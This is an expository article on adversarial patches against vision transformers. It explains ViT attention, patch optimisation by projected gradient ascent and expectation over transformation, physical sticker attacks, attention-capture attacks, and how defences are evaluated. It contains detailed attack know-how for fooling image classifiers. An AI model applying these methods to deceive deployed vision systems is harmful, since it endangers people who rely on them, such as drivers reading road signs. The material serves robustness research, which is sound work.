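# Adversarial patches against vision transformers, and defences that isolate and randomly transform suspicious tokens

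## How vision transformers read an image and what a patch attacker can do

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has replaced to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The rest of the image is unchanged. Patches are usually easy to see, such as a square of garish texture in the corner of a photograph or a sticker on a road sign. In the better-known kind of adversarial example, the attacker instead changes every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice.

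Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, are neural networks for image recognition that cut an image into small squares, turn each square into a vector called a token, and pass information between the tokens. A small patch overlaps only a few squares, so it enters the model through a few tokens. A defence can therefore try to find the suspicious tokens and neutralise them before they affect the answer. Several such defences score well against existing patches, but it is harder to test whether they can withstand an attacker who knows how they work.

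### From pixels to a class

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. Its ViT-B/16 model has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. "B" stands for Base, the smallest of the paper's three sizes, and "16" means the model divides an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels.

The model divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the resolution used in training, into 14 rows of 14 squares, 196 in all. Each square is 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it holds 768 numbers. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix (the linear embedding) to get a vector called a token. In ViT-Base the token also happens to have 768 numbers; in ViT-Large it has 1,024. The model then adds a class token at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no part of the image and starts with the same learned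 values every time. It gathers information from the other tokens, and the model predicts the class from it at the end. Before processing the sequence, the model adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens, because nothing else in the sequence records where each square was.

Up to this point, a patch changes only the tokens whose squares it overlaps. The first attention layer lets it influence other tokens too.

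The tokens go through 12 blocks of the same design, each with its own weights. If $Z$ is the table of all 197 tokens, one per row, a block computes

$$Z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(Z)) + Z, \qquad Z'' = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(Z')) + Z'.$$

LN is layer normalisation, which brings the entries of each token to a common scale. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step in which tokens exchange information. MLP is a small feed-forward network with an inner width of 3,072 that processes each token separately. The additions at the end of each equation are residual connections. They add the block's result to the token instead of overwriting it, so whatever a patch has put into a token passes to later layers by default.

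Self-attention itself is a weighted average. Three learned matrices turn each normalised token into a query (what it looks for), a key (what other tokens' queries match against) and a value (what it passes on). With all queries stacked in $Q$, all keys in $K$ and all values in $V$, one attention head computes

$$\mathrm{SA}(Z) = A V, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right).$$

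The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $QK^\top/\sqrt{D_h}$ is the attention logit, which scores how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. $D_h$ is the length of a query or key, 64 in ViT-B/16. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced transformers for machine translation, added the division by $\sqrt{D_h}$ because dot-product attention without it did worse than another form of attention when the vectors were long. The softmax exponentiates the logits and rescales each row to sum to 1. This gives the attention weight $A_{ij}$, the share of token $j$ in the head's output for token $i$. Every block of ViT-B/16 runs 12 such heads in parallel, joins their outputs and maps them back to 768 numbers with one more matrix.

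Two features of this formula help a patch capture attention. Each row sums to 1, so any weight one token gains comes from the others, and the exponential can turn a moderate increase in one logit into a large increase in weight. If all 197 logits in the class token's row are equal, each token gets about 0.5% of the weight. Raising one logit by 5 increases its token's share to 43%.

The attention formula also doesn't include the distance between tokens. A convolutional network, the older standard design for vision, mixes only neighbouring pixels in each layer and needs many layers to connect opposite corners. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance between the tokens each head combined and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image. A patch in a corner can therefore affect the class token in the first block.

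After the twelfth block, the model normalises the class token once more, and a classification head (a single linear layer in the fine-tuned models) turns it into one score per class. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. The head doesn't use the final versions of the other 196 tokens, so the image can affect the scores only through the class token.

### What the attacker controls

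The definition of a patch attack is a formula for pasting. For an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, a patch $p$ and a transformation $\tau$ that fixes the patch's position, size and rotation, the attacked image is

$$S(x, p, \tau) = (1 - M_\tau) \odot x + M_\tau \odot \tau(p).$$

Here $\tau(p)$ is the transformed patch on a blank canvas the size of the image, the mask $M_\tau$ is 1 where the patch lands and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker may use any colours inside the mask but may not change any pixels outside it.

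Finding a good patch is then an optimisation problem. An attacker who wants the model to output a target class $y_t$ looks for

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\log \Pr(y_t \mid S(x,p,\tau))\big],$$

where the average runs over a set of images and a range of transformations. A white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights, can compute the gradient of this objective with respect to every pixel of the patch and climb it in small steps:

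$$p \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(p + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_p J(p))\big),$$

with $J$ for the objective and $\alpha$ for the step size. This is projected gradient ascent (the literature mostly says "descent", PGD, after the version that minimises). The clipping is the projection: it brings any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the edge of it.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the main argument for treating PGD as the standard attack. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But their experiments used faint perturbations of whole images from two small datasets. The conjecture is therefore weaker support for testing a patch defence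 with PGD, where the attacker may also have to differentiate through the defence.

Ordinary adversarial images tend to stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises an image for its average effect across such changes. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so at each step the attacker samples new transformations, differentiates through them and follows the mean gradient. They tested 1,000 adversarial images made this way, each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the model output the attacker's class 96.4% of the time and the correct class 0.9% of the time. An adversarial 3D-printed turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

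The wider the range of transformations EOT covers, the larger the perturbation generally has to be. The method applies to any transformations that the attacker can sample and differentiate, whether the randomness comes from a hand-held camera or from a defender's own code.

### Four attacks and the ways they differ

Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested *STRAP-ViT*, a defence that picks out abnormal tokens and transforms them at random, against four attacks that recur in this literature.

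In the original paper, *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) trained one patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations. When they laid a printed copy next to a banana, a standard network's output changed from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%.

LaVAN (Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise) keeps the patch to about 2% of the image and away from the main object. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) optimised the gap between the target class's score and the original class's score, and did not attempt a physical attack.

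In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (GDPA), Li and Ji (2021) train a second network that takes an image and outputs both a patch pattern and a location for it. They report that this makes patches for new images 40 to 50 times faster than step-by-step optimisation.

Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) is a method for designing stickers for one particular object. It uses photographs of the object from many distances and angles, and penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made the classifier output the class they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

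All four can be targeted, meaning the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the model should predict. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class counts as success. A targeted patch can miss its target and still cause an error, so its success rate can understate how often the model is wrong.

Patches also differ in how far they generalise. An image-specific patch needs to work on only one image, often at one location, while a universal patch has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Karmon and colleagues made both kinds, using 42 by 42 pixel patches on 299 by 299 pixel images. Moving one of their image-specific patches by a single pixel was enough to bring back the original class. They made the universal patches by drawing a random image and location at every optimisation step. Placed in the bottom right corner of 100 new images, these patches produced the target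 class in 74.1% of attempts and a misclassification of some kind in 78.9%.

A patch meant to work on any image needs to cover more area than one fitted to a single image. Karmon and colleagues report that a white-box patch of the kind Brown introduced has to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of conditions. GDPA, which fits the pattern and location to each image, reached 96.3% untargeted success on ImageNet with 1% of the pixels, against 89.2% for LaVAN in the same comparison. The comparison probably understates LaVAN's success rate, because Li and Ji gave it 50 optimisation steps, while Karmon and colleagues had allowed up to 10,000 for their image-specific noise.

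A digital attacker can set pixel values exactly, while a printed patch has to work despite the changes introduced by the printer, the lighting and the lens. Some digital attacks use patches that no printer or screen could produce. When Karmon and colleagues allowed pixel values outside the range an image file can hold, their universal patches caused an error in 100% of attempts, up from 78.9%.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on a defence with guarantees, classes the Brown and LaVAN attacks as white-box, meaning that they use the model's internals. It contrasts them with PatchAttack, which uses reinforcement learning to find patches without that access. Brown and colleagues also tried an intermediate case, training a patch on four networks and testing it on a fifth.

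The Brown, LaVAN and RP2 experiments all used convolutional networks because vision transformers did not exist yet. The same method can be applied to transformers unchanged, since it requires only a model with a gradient, but experiments are needed to determine how well the resulting patches work on them.

### How many tokens a patch reaches

An upright patch of 40 by 40 pixels covers 3.2% of the 224 by 224 image. Its area equals that of 6.25 squares, but it always touches at least nine because each side is 2.5 squares long. Along each axis, it overlaps three squares if it starts within the first nine pixel positions of a square, and four if it starts later. It therefore touches 9, 12 or 16 squares, with probabilities of about 32%, 49% and 19% if all alignments are equally likely.

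| Side of patch (pixels) | Share of image | Area in squares | Squares touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.0% | 4 | 4 to 9 |
| 40 | 3.2% | 6.25 | 9 to 16 |
| 50 | 5.0% | 9.8 | 16 to 25 |

The last row is about the largest square patch within the 5% that Chattopadhyay and colleagues give as an example of an attacker's limit.

Most of the squares a patch touches are only partly covered. The 40-pixel patch fills at most four squares completely, and at some alignments just one. An attacker who controls the patch's position also controls its alignment. A corner square may contain as few as one patch pixel out of 256. Tokens that contain the patch therefore vary in how much of it they contain, and a defender who scores tokens for abnormality will presumably find the fully covered ones easier to catch than those at the patch's edges.

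### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that it still classifies correctly. Robust accuracy depends on the attack and the number of patches, so the figure is meaningless unless both are specified. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) reports 79.8% clean accuracy for its defence and 46.3% robust accuracy under four simultaneous LaVAN patches of 1% each.

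Many evaluations use a fixed patch. The experimenter optimises it against the undefended model, then switches the defence on and counts the correct answers. The attacker in such a test may be white-box, knowing every weight of the transformer, yet know nothing about the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack, by contrast, as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it and restricted only by the threat model (here the size and number of patches).

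Accuracy against a fixed patch can only overstate accuracy against such an attacker, and the reason is elementary. Let $c(x,p)$ be 1 if the defended model classifies image $x$ correctly with patch $p$ on it, and 0 if it does not. For any particular patch $p_0$ that the rules allow,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p}\, c(x_i,p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i,p_0).$$

The right side is robust accuracy against the fixed patch. The left side is accuracy when the attacker picks the worst patch for each image. It cannot exceed the right side, because an adaptive attacker who finds nothing better can always reuse the fixed patch. The argument also holds if the attacker must use one universal patch for all images. It holds for a randomised defence too, if $c$ is the probability of a correct answer.

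The inequality doesn't show how large the gap is. Running more attacks and reporting the most damaging one may narrow it only a little. If two patches each break a different half of the test images, robust accuracy is 50% against either patch but 0% against an attacker who chooses the patch for each image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommended taking the worst case for each image before averaging, and pointed out that even this gives only a lower bound on the true worst-case error, since there may be attacks that nobody has tried.

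Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences against adversarial examples soon turn out to be wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and must be tuned to each defence. A failed adaptive attack is therefore stronger evidence that a defence is robust when more skill and effort went into the attack.

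Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a mathematical proof rules out any successful patch within a stated size and number. For a given threat model, it is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and the lowest accuracy measured under any attack is an upper bound. The proof applies only to the stated threat model, so a proof for one patch of up to 2% of the image does not cover a patch of 3%, or two patches of 1% in opposite corners.

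## One patch tested on transformers and on comparable convolutional networks

Self-attention could make a transformer easier to fool with a patch than a convolutional network, because it gives a patch anywhere in the image a direct route to the class token. It could also make the transformer harder to fool, because it lets the model give a useless token almost no weight. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared the two kinds of network under matched conditions and found both effects.

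### Matching the models

Published models are a poor basis for this comparison because they differ in training as well as architecture. The original vision transformers were trained on extra data before ImageNet, while the standard convolutional baseline, ResNet, was not. Some ResNet variants also stabilise training with weight standardisation and group normalisation. Gu and colleagues tested whether such details matter by training a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. One patch fooled it on 51.3% of images with weight standardisation alone and on 71.1% with both techniques, although clean accuracy was almost the same (93.6% and 93.8%).

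They therefore built two matched pairs, each consisting of a transformer and a ResNet trained with exactly the same recipe. The transformers came from the DeiT family (Data-efficient Image Transformers), which has the ViT design but needs only ImageNet for training. DeiT-small has 22 million parameters and 79.9% clean accuracy, against 25 million and 78.8% for ResNet50. DeiT-tiny and ResNet18 are less closely matched in size, at 5 million and 12 million parameters.

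The attack was untargeted LaVAN, which fills one 16 by 16 pixel square with random noise, then changes the noise over 10,000 gradient steps to make the correct class less likely. The patch covers 0.5% of the image and lines up with the transformer's token grid, so it controls one token completely. The fooling rate is the share of images that the model gets wrong under attack, among those that both models in the pair classified correctly before the attack.

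Gu and colleagues also damaged image squares with 15 kinds of ordinary, non-adversarial corruption, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity. The table gives fooling rates in per cent for both experiments.

| Image squares changed | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, adversarial | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
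| 3, adversarial | 77.1 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 99.9 |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |
| 32, corrupted | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96, corrupted | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| 160, corrupted | 43.4 | 22.1 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
| 196 (all), corrupted | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |

Attacking one square fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet50, and attacking two fooled DeiT-small on nearly every image. Ordinary corruption affected ResNet50 more. Damaging 32 squares caused it to misclassify 3.7% of images, compared with 1.8% for DeiT-small. A transformer's tolerance of noise or occlusion is therefore no evidence that it will tolerate an adversarial patch.

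The adversarial result held when the target class was chosen at random, with one patch succeeding on 24.9% of images for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet50. Successful attacks also needed fewer steps on the transformer, an average of 294 against 455. Although all of these rates are lower bounds on the true vulnerability, the gap is too wide and consistent to be a quirk of one setting. However, it comes from only two pairs of models and a single training recipe.

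### Where the attention goes

Gu and colleagues attribute both parts of the result to self-attention. Their first piece of evidence is a gradient map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the score of a class. A 16-pixel patch takes up about 0.5% of the image. It held 0.42% of the total gradient for the correct class on ResNet50, roughly in proportion to its area, but 1.98% on DeiT-small. The largest gradient in the image fell inside the patch in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small and 0.17% on ResNet50.

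So on the transformer, the patch receives far more than its share of the gradient, though most of the gradient stays elsewhere, usually on the object. Gradients are only a proxy for attention, so the researchers also used a more direct method, attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each image square contributes to the class token. The resulting maps show attention moving to the adversarial patch. They also show it moving away from squares with ordinary corruption when these cover the main object, while the feature maps of the ResNet barely change. The maps are only examples, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how often it operates.

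MLP-Mixer is a better test of the explanation because it cuts the image into the same squares but mixes information between tokens with ordinary feed-forward layers instead of attention. One patch fooled its Base version on 31.4% of images, close to the ResNet50 figure and about half the rate for DeiT-small. Cutting an image into squares therefore can't fully explain DeiT-small's higher rate. Mixer and DeiT also differ in other ways that may contribute, but the result points to attention.

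### Smoothing the attention

If one token can take too much attention, an obvious remedy is to make the softmax less sharp. Gu and colleagues divide every attention logit $Z_{ij}$ by a temperature $T$ greater than 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(Z_{ik}/T)}.$$

A token whose logit is 5 higher than those of 196 equal tokens gets about 6% of the weight at $T=2$, down from 43% at $T=1$. Raising the temperature needs no retraining in principle, and it doesn't change how the tokens rank by weight.

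They plot lower vulnerability at each temperature they tried, with little loss of clean accuracy, but they don't quantify the gain in the text. The method helped DeiT and LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention. It hardly helped Swin, a transformer that already limits each attention step to a local window of tokens.

Their mathematical argument for smoothing is weaker than the plot. They assume that the patch receives nearly all of the attention, and conclude that smoothing keeps a token closer to its value on the clean image. This can't hold in general, because on an image with no patch, ordinary attention already gives the token its clean value and smoothing changes it. Whether smoothing helps depends on how much attention the patch received before smoothing, and the gradient maps suggest that this is often well below the level they assume.

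An attacker can also compensate by doubling the logit lead. At $T=2$, a lead of 10 brings the weight back to 43%. This may not always be possible, because layer normalisation limits how large a logit a token can produce, but the temperature itself sets no limit. The remedy makes a successful patch harder to find, but measuring how much harder requires an attack on the smoothed model.

### Position and alignment

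The patch's position matters less on a transformer than on a convolutional network. Gu and colleagues attacked every square of the grid in turn and found similar fooling rates everywhere on DeiT, while successful attacks on ResNet clustered in the centre. ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, which could explain the ResNet pattern, so they repeated the test on images whose objects sat in the corners. ResNet was still most vulnerable in the centre. DeiT's rates also stayed even on images with strictly central objects. They suggest that this is because a central pixel reaches more neurons in a convolutional network, whereas every token in a transformer can interact with every other. An attacker who can only reach the edge of the picture therefore loses little against a DeiT, and a defender can't save effort by checking the middle first.

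Alignment with the token grid matters much more. When they optimised a patch on one square of the grid and then shifted it by a single pixel, it fooled DeiT-small on less than 0.3% of images. When they shifted it by 16 pixels, exactly onto the next square, it fooled 8.1% to 8.4%. They describe patches shifted this way as still highly effective, which overstates the result, since the patch fooled 61.5% before the shift. On DeiT-tiny, the success rate after a 16-pixel shift was 28% to 29%. On ResNet50, it was at most 0.5% after any shift.

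An attacker can still design an effective patch for an off-grid position. When Gu and colleagues placed the patch at a random location and optimised it there, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell only to 47.9%, still above ResNet's. The patch is somewhat weaker there because it shares several tokens with the original image instead of filling one. A patch optimised on the grid fails almost completely after a one-pixel shift because it was never trained for its new position.

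Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, varied how much of each token the attacker controls. Their attack changes only the few image squares with the largest gradients. Vision transformers did worse than ResNets when each patch filled a whole 16-pixel square, but as well or better when patches were smaller than a token. Smaller patches give the attacker fewer pixels against both kinds of network, so this doesn't explain the change in ranking. Joshi and colleagues infer that transformers can compensate for disturbances inside a token.

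Partial control of a token handicaps an attacker only if the changes can't be spread over many tokens. In the same paper, ViT-224, a transformer with 224-pixel inputs, kept 6.0% accuracy when the attacker changed 256 freely chosen single pixels, and 13.6% when the attacker changed one complete square of 256 pixels. A physical sticker has to stay in one piece, so the handicap does apply to it.

*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) removes the need for alignment by training the patch at random positions. A small convolutional network turns random noise into a patch (the G-Patch), which is pasted at a random position in an image. Gradients from the unchanged target model are used to train the network. Training over many images and positions produces a single universal, targeted patch that works wherever it is placed. This is expectation over transformation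 with position as the random variable. Shao presents the generator as the advance over direct optimisation, but the published results don't compare it with direct optimisation over random positions, which Brown and colleagues had used to make their patches in 2017.

| Side of patch (pixels) | Share of image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
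| 64 | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

The last three columns give Shao's targeted success rates. Patch size accounts for much of the success. Whatever its alignment, an 80-pixel patch fully covers at least 16 image squares, and a 48-pixel patch at least four. In the earlier experiment, four fully controlled squares were enough to fool DeiT-small on every image, but those patches were untargeted and each was fitted to a single image. The 48-pixel G-Patch reached its target on only 6.7% of images with ViT-B/16. A patch can work without being aligned to the image squares, but one that must also be universal and targeted needs far more area.

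Shao also printed patches, photographed them with a phone and showed examples in which ViT-B/16 predicted the attacker's target class at different angles and in indoor and outdoor light. Shao did not report a success rate for the photographs.

A defender could also exploit misalignment by hiding the grid from the attacker, since a service may resize or pad an image before dividing it into squares. That secrecy looks fragile, because Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size* (where "patch" means the model's image square), recovered the square size and resizing rules of commercial vision-language models, including versions of GPT and Claude, just by finding which coloured grids the models miscounted.

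### How far training changes the ranking

Gu and colleagues held training constant. Someone choosing between finished models is choosing the training as well as the architecture, and the ranking of transformers and convolutional networks is much less stable in that comparison.

Joshi and colleagues tested their 2021 token attack on models with published weights, using 300 ImageNet images. When the attack altered one square of each image, robust accuracy was 49.5% for ResNet-101, 19.9% for ResNet-50, 17.3% for DeiT and 13.6% for ViT-224. These results fit the claim that convolutional networks are more robust than transformers, although ResNet-50 and DeiT differ by only eight images.

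*A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, a later workshop version by Joshi, Akula and colleagues, uses 10,000 images and many more models. The transformer ViT-224 scored 59.5%, higher than ResNet50 (38.3%) and the improved ResNet101-D (54.5%) but lower than ConvNeXt V2-Base (64.5%), a newer convolutional network. DeiT3-Small scored only 21.3%. The score for the model labelled ViT-224 was 46 points higher than in the earlier paper, a larger difference than the gap between architectures in either pair that Gu's group had matched.

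These results are consistent with the matched experiment, which kept the recipe fixed and found that switching from a ResNet to a plain transformer with global attention raised vulnerability to an aligned patch. When recipes differ, pretraining, model size and design can outweigh that effect. "Transformers are more vulnerable to patches" is therefore a fair summary of the matched experiment, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two particular products is more vulnerable.

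It is less clear which parts of training help. Joshi and colleagues suggest that BEiT benefits from its pretraining, in which the model fills in masked parts of an image and may learn not to depend on any single token. The results only partly support this, since BEiT-Large kept 67.6% but BEiT-Base kept 54.5%, less than the ordinary ViT-224. CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, was vulnerable even to one attacked square. Fine-tuning it on the classification task helped against small attacks, but its accuracy still fell to nearly zero when the attacker had more than four squares.

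Gu and colleagues found Swin as robust as convolutional networks. They suggested that a single patch can't take over its attention because attention is limited to local windows that shift between layers. Joshi and colleagues measured 73.1% robust accuracy for Swin-Base under the one-square attack, among the best of the models they tested. When they trained versions of Swin with different shifts, robust accuracy under 16-pixel patches rose from 33.5% with no shift to 36.2% with a shift of one and 42.5% with two, then fell to 38.1% with three.

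Yet Swin-B was the easiest of the three targets for the G-Patch. Shao attributes this to Swin's emphasis on low-level features. Patch size may matter as well. Swin's local windows plausibly confine the damage from one small square but protect less once a patch fills whole windows. The experiments also differ in their training and in whether the patch was universal and targeted, so they can't separate these explanations. So far, Swin's advantage has been shown only for small patches fitted to individual images.

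### Patches that cross between architectures

An attacker who doesn't have the target model might make the patch on a convolutional network and hope that it also works on the target. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, took a technique for making patches against convolutional person detectors, adapted its loss to classification, and ran a separate optimisation of 3,000 to 5,300 steps for each of four transformers. They report attack success rates of 40.04% to 99.97% and conclude that patches transfer from one architecture to the other. Because they optimised for each transformer separately, their results show only that the technique transfers, which should be true of any attack that needs only gradients.

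The test was easy for the attacker. The models only had to decide whether an image showed a person, and the attack succeeded if they missed the person. The patches had simulated creases like those in clothing and covered 30% to 60% of the image at random positions, enough to hide much of a person. Cools and colleagues leave a comparison with random-noise patches to future work, so we don't know what share of the errors came from occlusion alone.

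All four models share the ViT-B/16 design, yet their rates differ widely. The model pretrained on the large ImageNet-21k collection had the lowest rate, 40.04%, against 66.40% for the one pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k. The original DINO, which learns without labels, failed almost completely at 99.97%, and its successor DINOv3 was at 65.17%. These differences are consistent with a strong effect of pretraining, but the comparison has only one model per method and one random seed.

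Patches optimised on convolutional networks transfer poorly to transformers. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested 5,000 images with ten patches that other researchers had optimised on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9% for ResNet-50, which was not used to make the patches, but only from 85.1% to 82.7% for ViT-B/16 and from 85.7% to 83.7% for Swin-Tiny. Kumar and Agarwal describe the transformers as more resilient. But none of the patches was optimised on either transformer, so the experiment measures transfer, and almost any transformer would look safe in it.

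The low transfer agrees with Gu and colleagues, whose one-square patches fooled the target model on at most 2.2% of images when moved between any two of their four models. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of weaknesses in transformers, finds that adversarial examples in general also transfer poorly between transformers and convolutional networks, in both directions. It also warns that early claims of transformer robustness often rested on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Attackers can overcome the low transfer by designing a patch for both kinds of model. For image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, *OmniPatch* (2026) optimises one universal patch first on a transformer and then on a transformer and a convolutional network together, rewarding changes that push both in the same direction.

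Recent vision encoders are still vulnerable to patches designed for their kind of model. *InfraPatch* (2026) reports targeted greyscale patches against four CLIP-type encoders adapted to infrared images. The patches made the models classify birds, dogs, buses, stop signs and aeroplanes as giraffes. They succeeded on 95% of images with the original CLIP, 91% with MetaCLIP, 93% with EVA-CLIP and all 132 images with OpenCLIP. All four encoders are transformers, so these rates do not show whether a convolutional encoder with the same training would have been more resistant.

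## Attacks aimed at attention and the class token

The patches in the matched comparison were optimised only to cause a wrong answer, and attention moved towards them as a side effect. Two other attacks made attention part of the objective. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) introduced Attention-Fool, which raises the attention logits of the token under the patch. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack of the same name that raises the token's attention weights and also chooses which image square to attack.

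Both are white-box attacks that use a patch exactly filling one image square. They therefore depend on the patch lining up with the token grid, a requirement that Shao set out to remove.

### How one token captures a query

Take again the case in which all 197 keys match the class token's query equally well, so that each token gets about 0.5% of the attention. If the logit of the patch's token now rises by $\Delta$ while the others stay the same, its attention weight becomes

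$$a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + 196}.$$

The weight reaches one half when $e^{\Delta} = 196$, a rise of $\ln 196$, or about 5.3. It reaches 99% when $e^{\Delta} = 99 \times 196$, a rise of about 9.9. The weight grows slowly at first, so a rise of 2 gives the token only 3.6% of the attention, and a rise of 4 gives it 22%. In a real image the logits are not equal, and the patch's logit also has to exceed that of the key that already matches best.

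Attention alone doesn't change the class, because $a$ sets only how much of the token's value the query receives. If $v_p$ is that value and $\bar v$ is the weighted average of all the other values, the head's output for the class token is

$$o = a\,v_p + (1-a)\,\bar v.$$

Capture therefore reduces the share of attention on the rest of the image, from 99.5% to 50% when $a$ reaches one half. It also amplifies whatever the attacker has put into $v_p$. A change in $v_p$ moves the output by $a$ times that change, so raising $a$ from its starting value of 0.5% to 50% makes the effect about a hundred times larger.

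The block adds this output, combined with those of the other heads, to the class token's existing value, so capturing one head in one layer rarely determines the prediction. ViT-B/16 has 144 heads across its 12 layers. The patch can also influence the class token indirectly. If the queries of ordinary tokens attend to the patch, those tokens pick up its content, and the class token can receive it from them in a later layer.

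### Why ordinary attacks underuse attention

An ordinary attack follows the gradient of the classification loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the correct class less probability. Suppose a small change in the patch changes its token's value by $dv_p$ and its logit by $dz$. The head's output changes by

$$do = a\,dv_p + a(1-a)(v_p - \bar v)\,dz.$$

The left term is the gradient through the value, and the right term is the gradient through the attention weight. Lovisotto and colleagues measured both contributions in pretrained models and found that the attention contribution was typically about 20 times smaller in the first six layers. They attribute this to the softmax, whose gradients become tiny when it is saturated, and conclude that gradient attacks treat the attention weights almost as constants. PGD makes this worse because it uses only the sign of each pixel's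 total gradient, which the larger contribution usually determines.

The gradient is also a poor guide to the effect of a large change in the logit. If all logits start equal and the patch's logit rises by 5.3, a linear extrapolation from the softmax's slope gives the patch a weight of about 3%, but its true weight is 50%.

The factor of 20 is a median over tokens and heads on unattacked images, so it describes the start of an attack. It also varies with depth. Averaged over 100 images, the ratio in ViT-B was 0.03 in the fifth layer but 0.25 in the twelfth, and in the smaller ViT-S it reached 0.47 in the last layer. The slope of the softmax also rises as a patch gains attention, until the attention weight reaches one half. Ordinary attacks are biased against using attention but can still use it, which fits the attention maps that Gu and colleagues drew for ordinary patches.

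Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, held the attention weights constant when computing the gradient for an attack on ViT-B/16. They made faint perturbations to whole images and tested the images on other models. The success rate rose from under 30% to 42.5% on other transformers, and from 10.6% to 18.8% on ordinary convolutional networks. An attacker can therefore find harmful perturbations using only the gradient through the values.

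The attention weights still changed under their attack whenever the pixels did, because only the gradient calculation held the weights constant. The attack improved transfer to other models, where it helps to ignore the peculiarities of one model's attention, but an attacker who has the target model wants to exploit those peculiarities.

### When capture is easy

To find out what lets an attacker capture attention, Lovisotto and colleagues simulated a single attention head. They drew each coordinate of the input vectors from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The query projection multiplied the input by $-w$, and the key projection multiplied it by $w$. The attacker could change each coordinate of one input by at most $\varepsilon$, and succeeded if at least 95% of the queries each placed at least 99% of their attention on that input's key.

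The attack subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every coordinate. Working through the dot product, this raises the logit by an average of

$$\varepsilon\, w^2 \mu \sqrt{d_k},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of dimensions. The formula accounts for all three conditions that they found in the simulation. Capture takes a smaller change when the projection weights are large, when the dimension is high, and when the inputs are uncentred, meaning that their mean is far from zero.

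When inputs are uncentred, a single move can bring a key closer to nearly all the queries, because the queries form one cluster and the keys another, and all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from any key. When inputs are centred, keys and queries are mixed together, so moving a key brings it closer to some queries and further from others.

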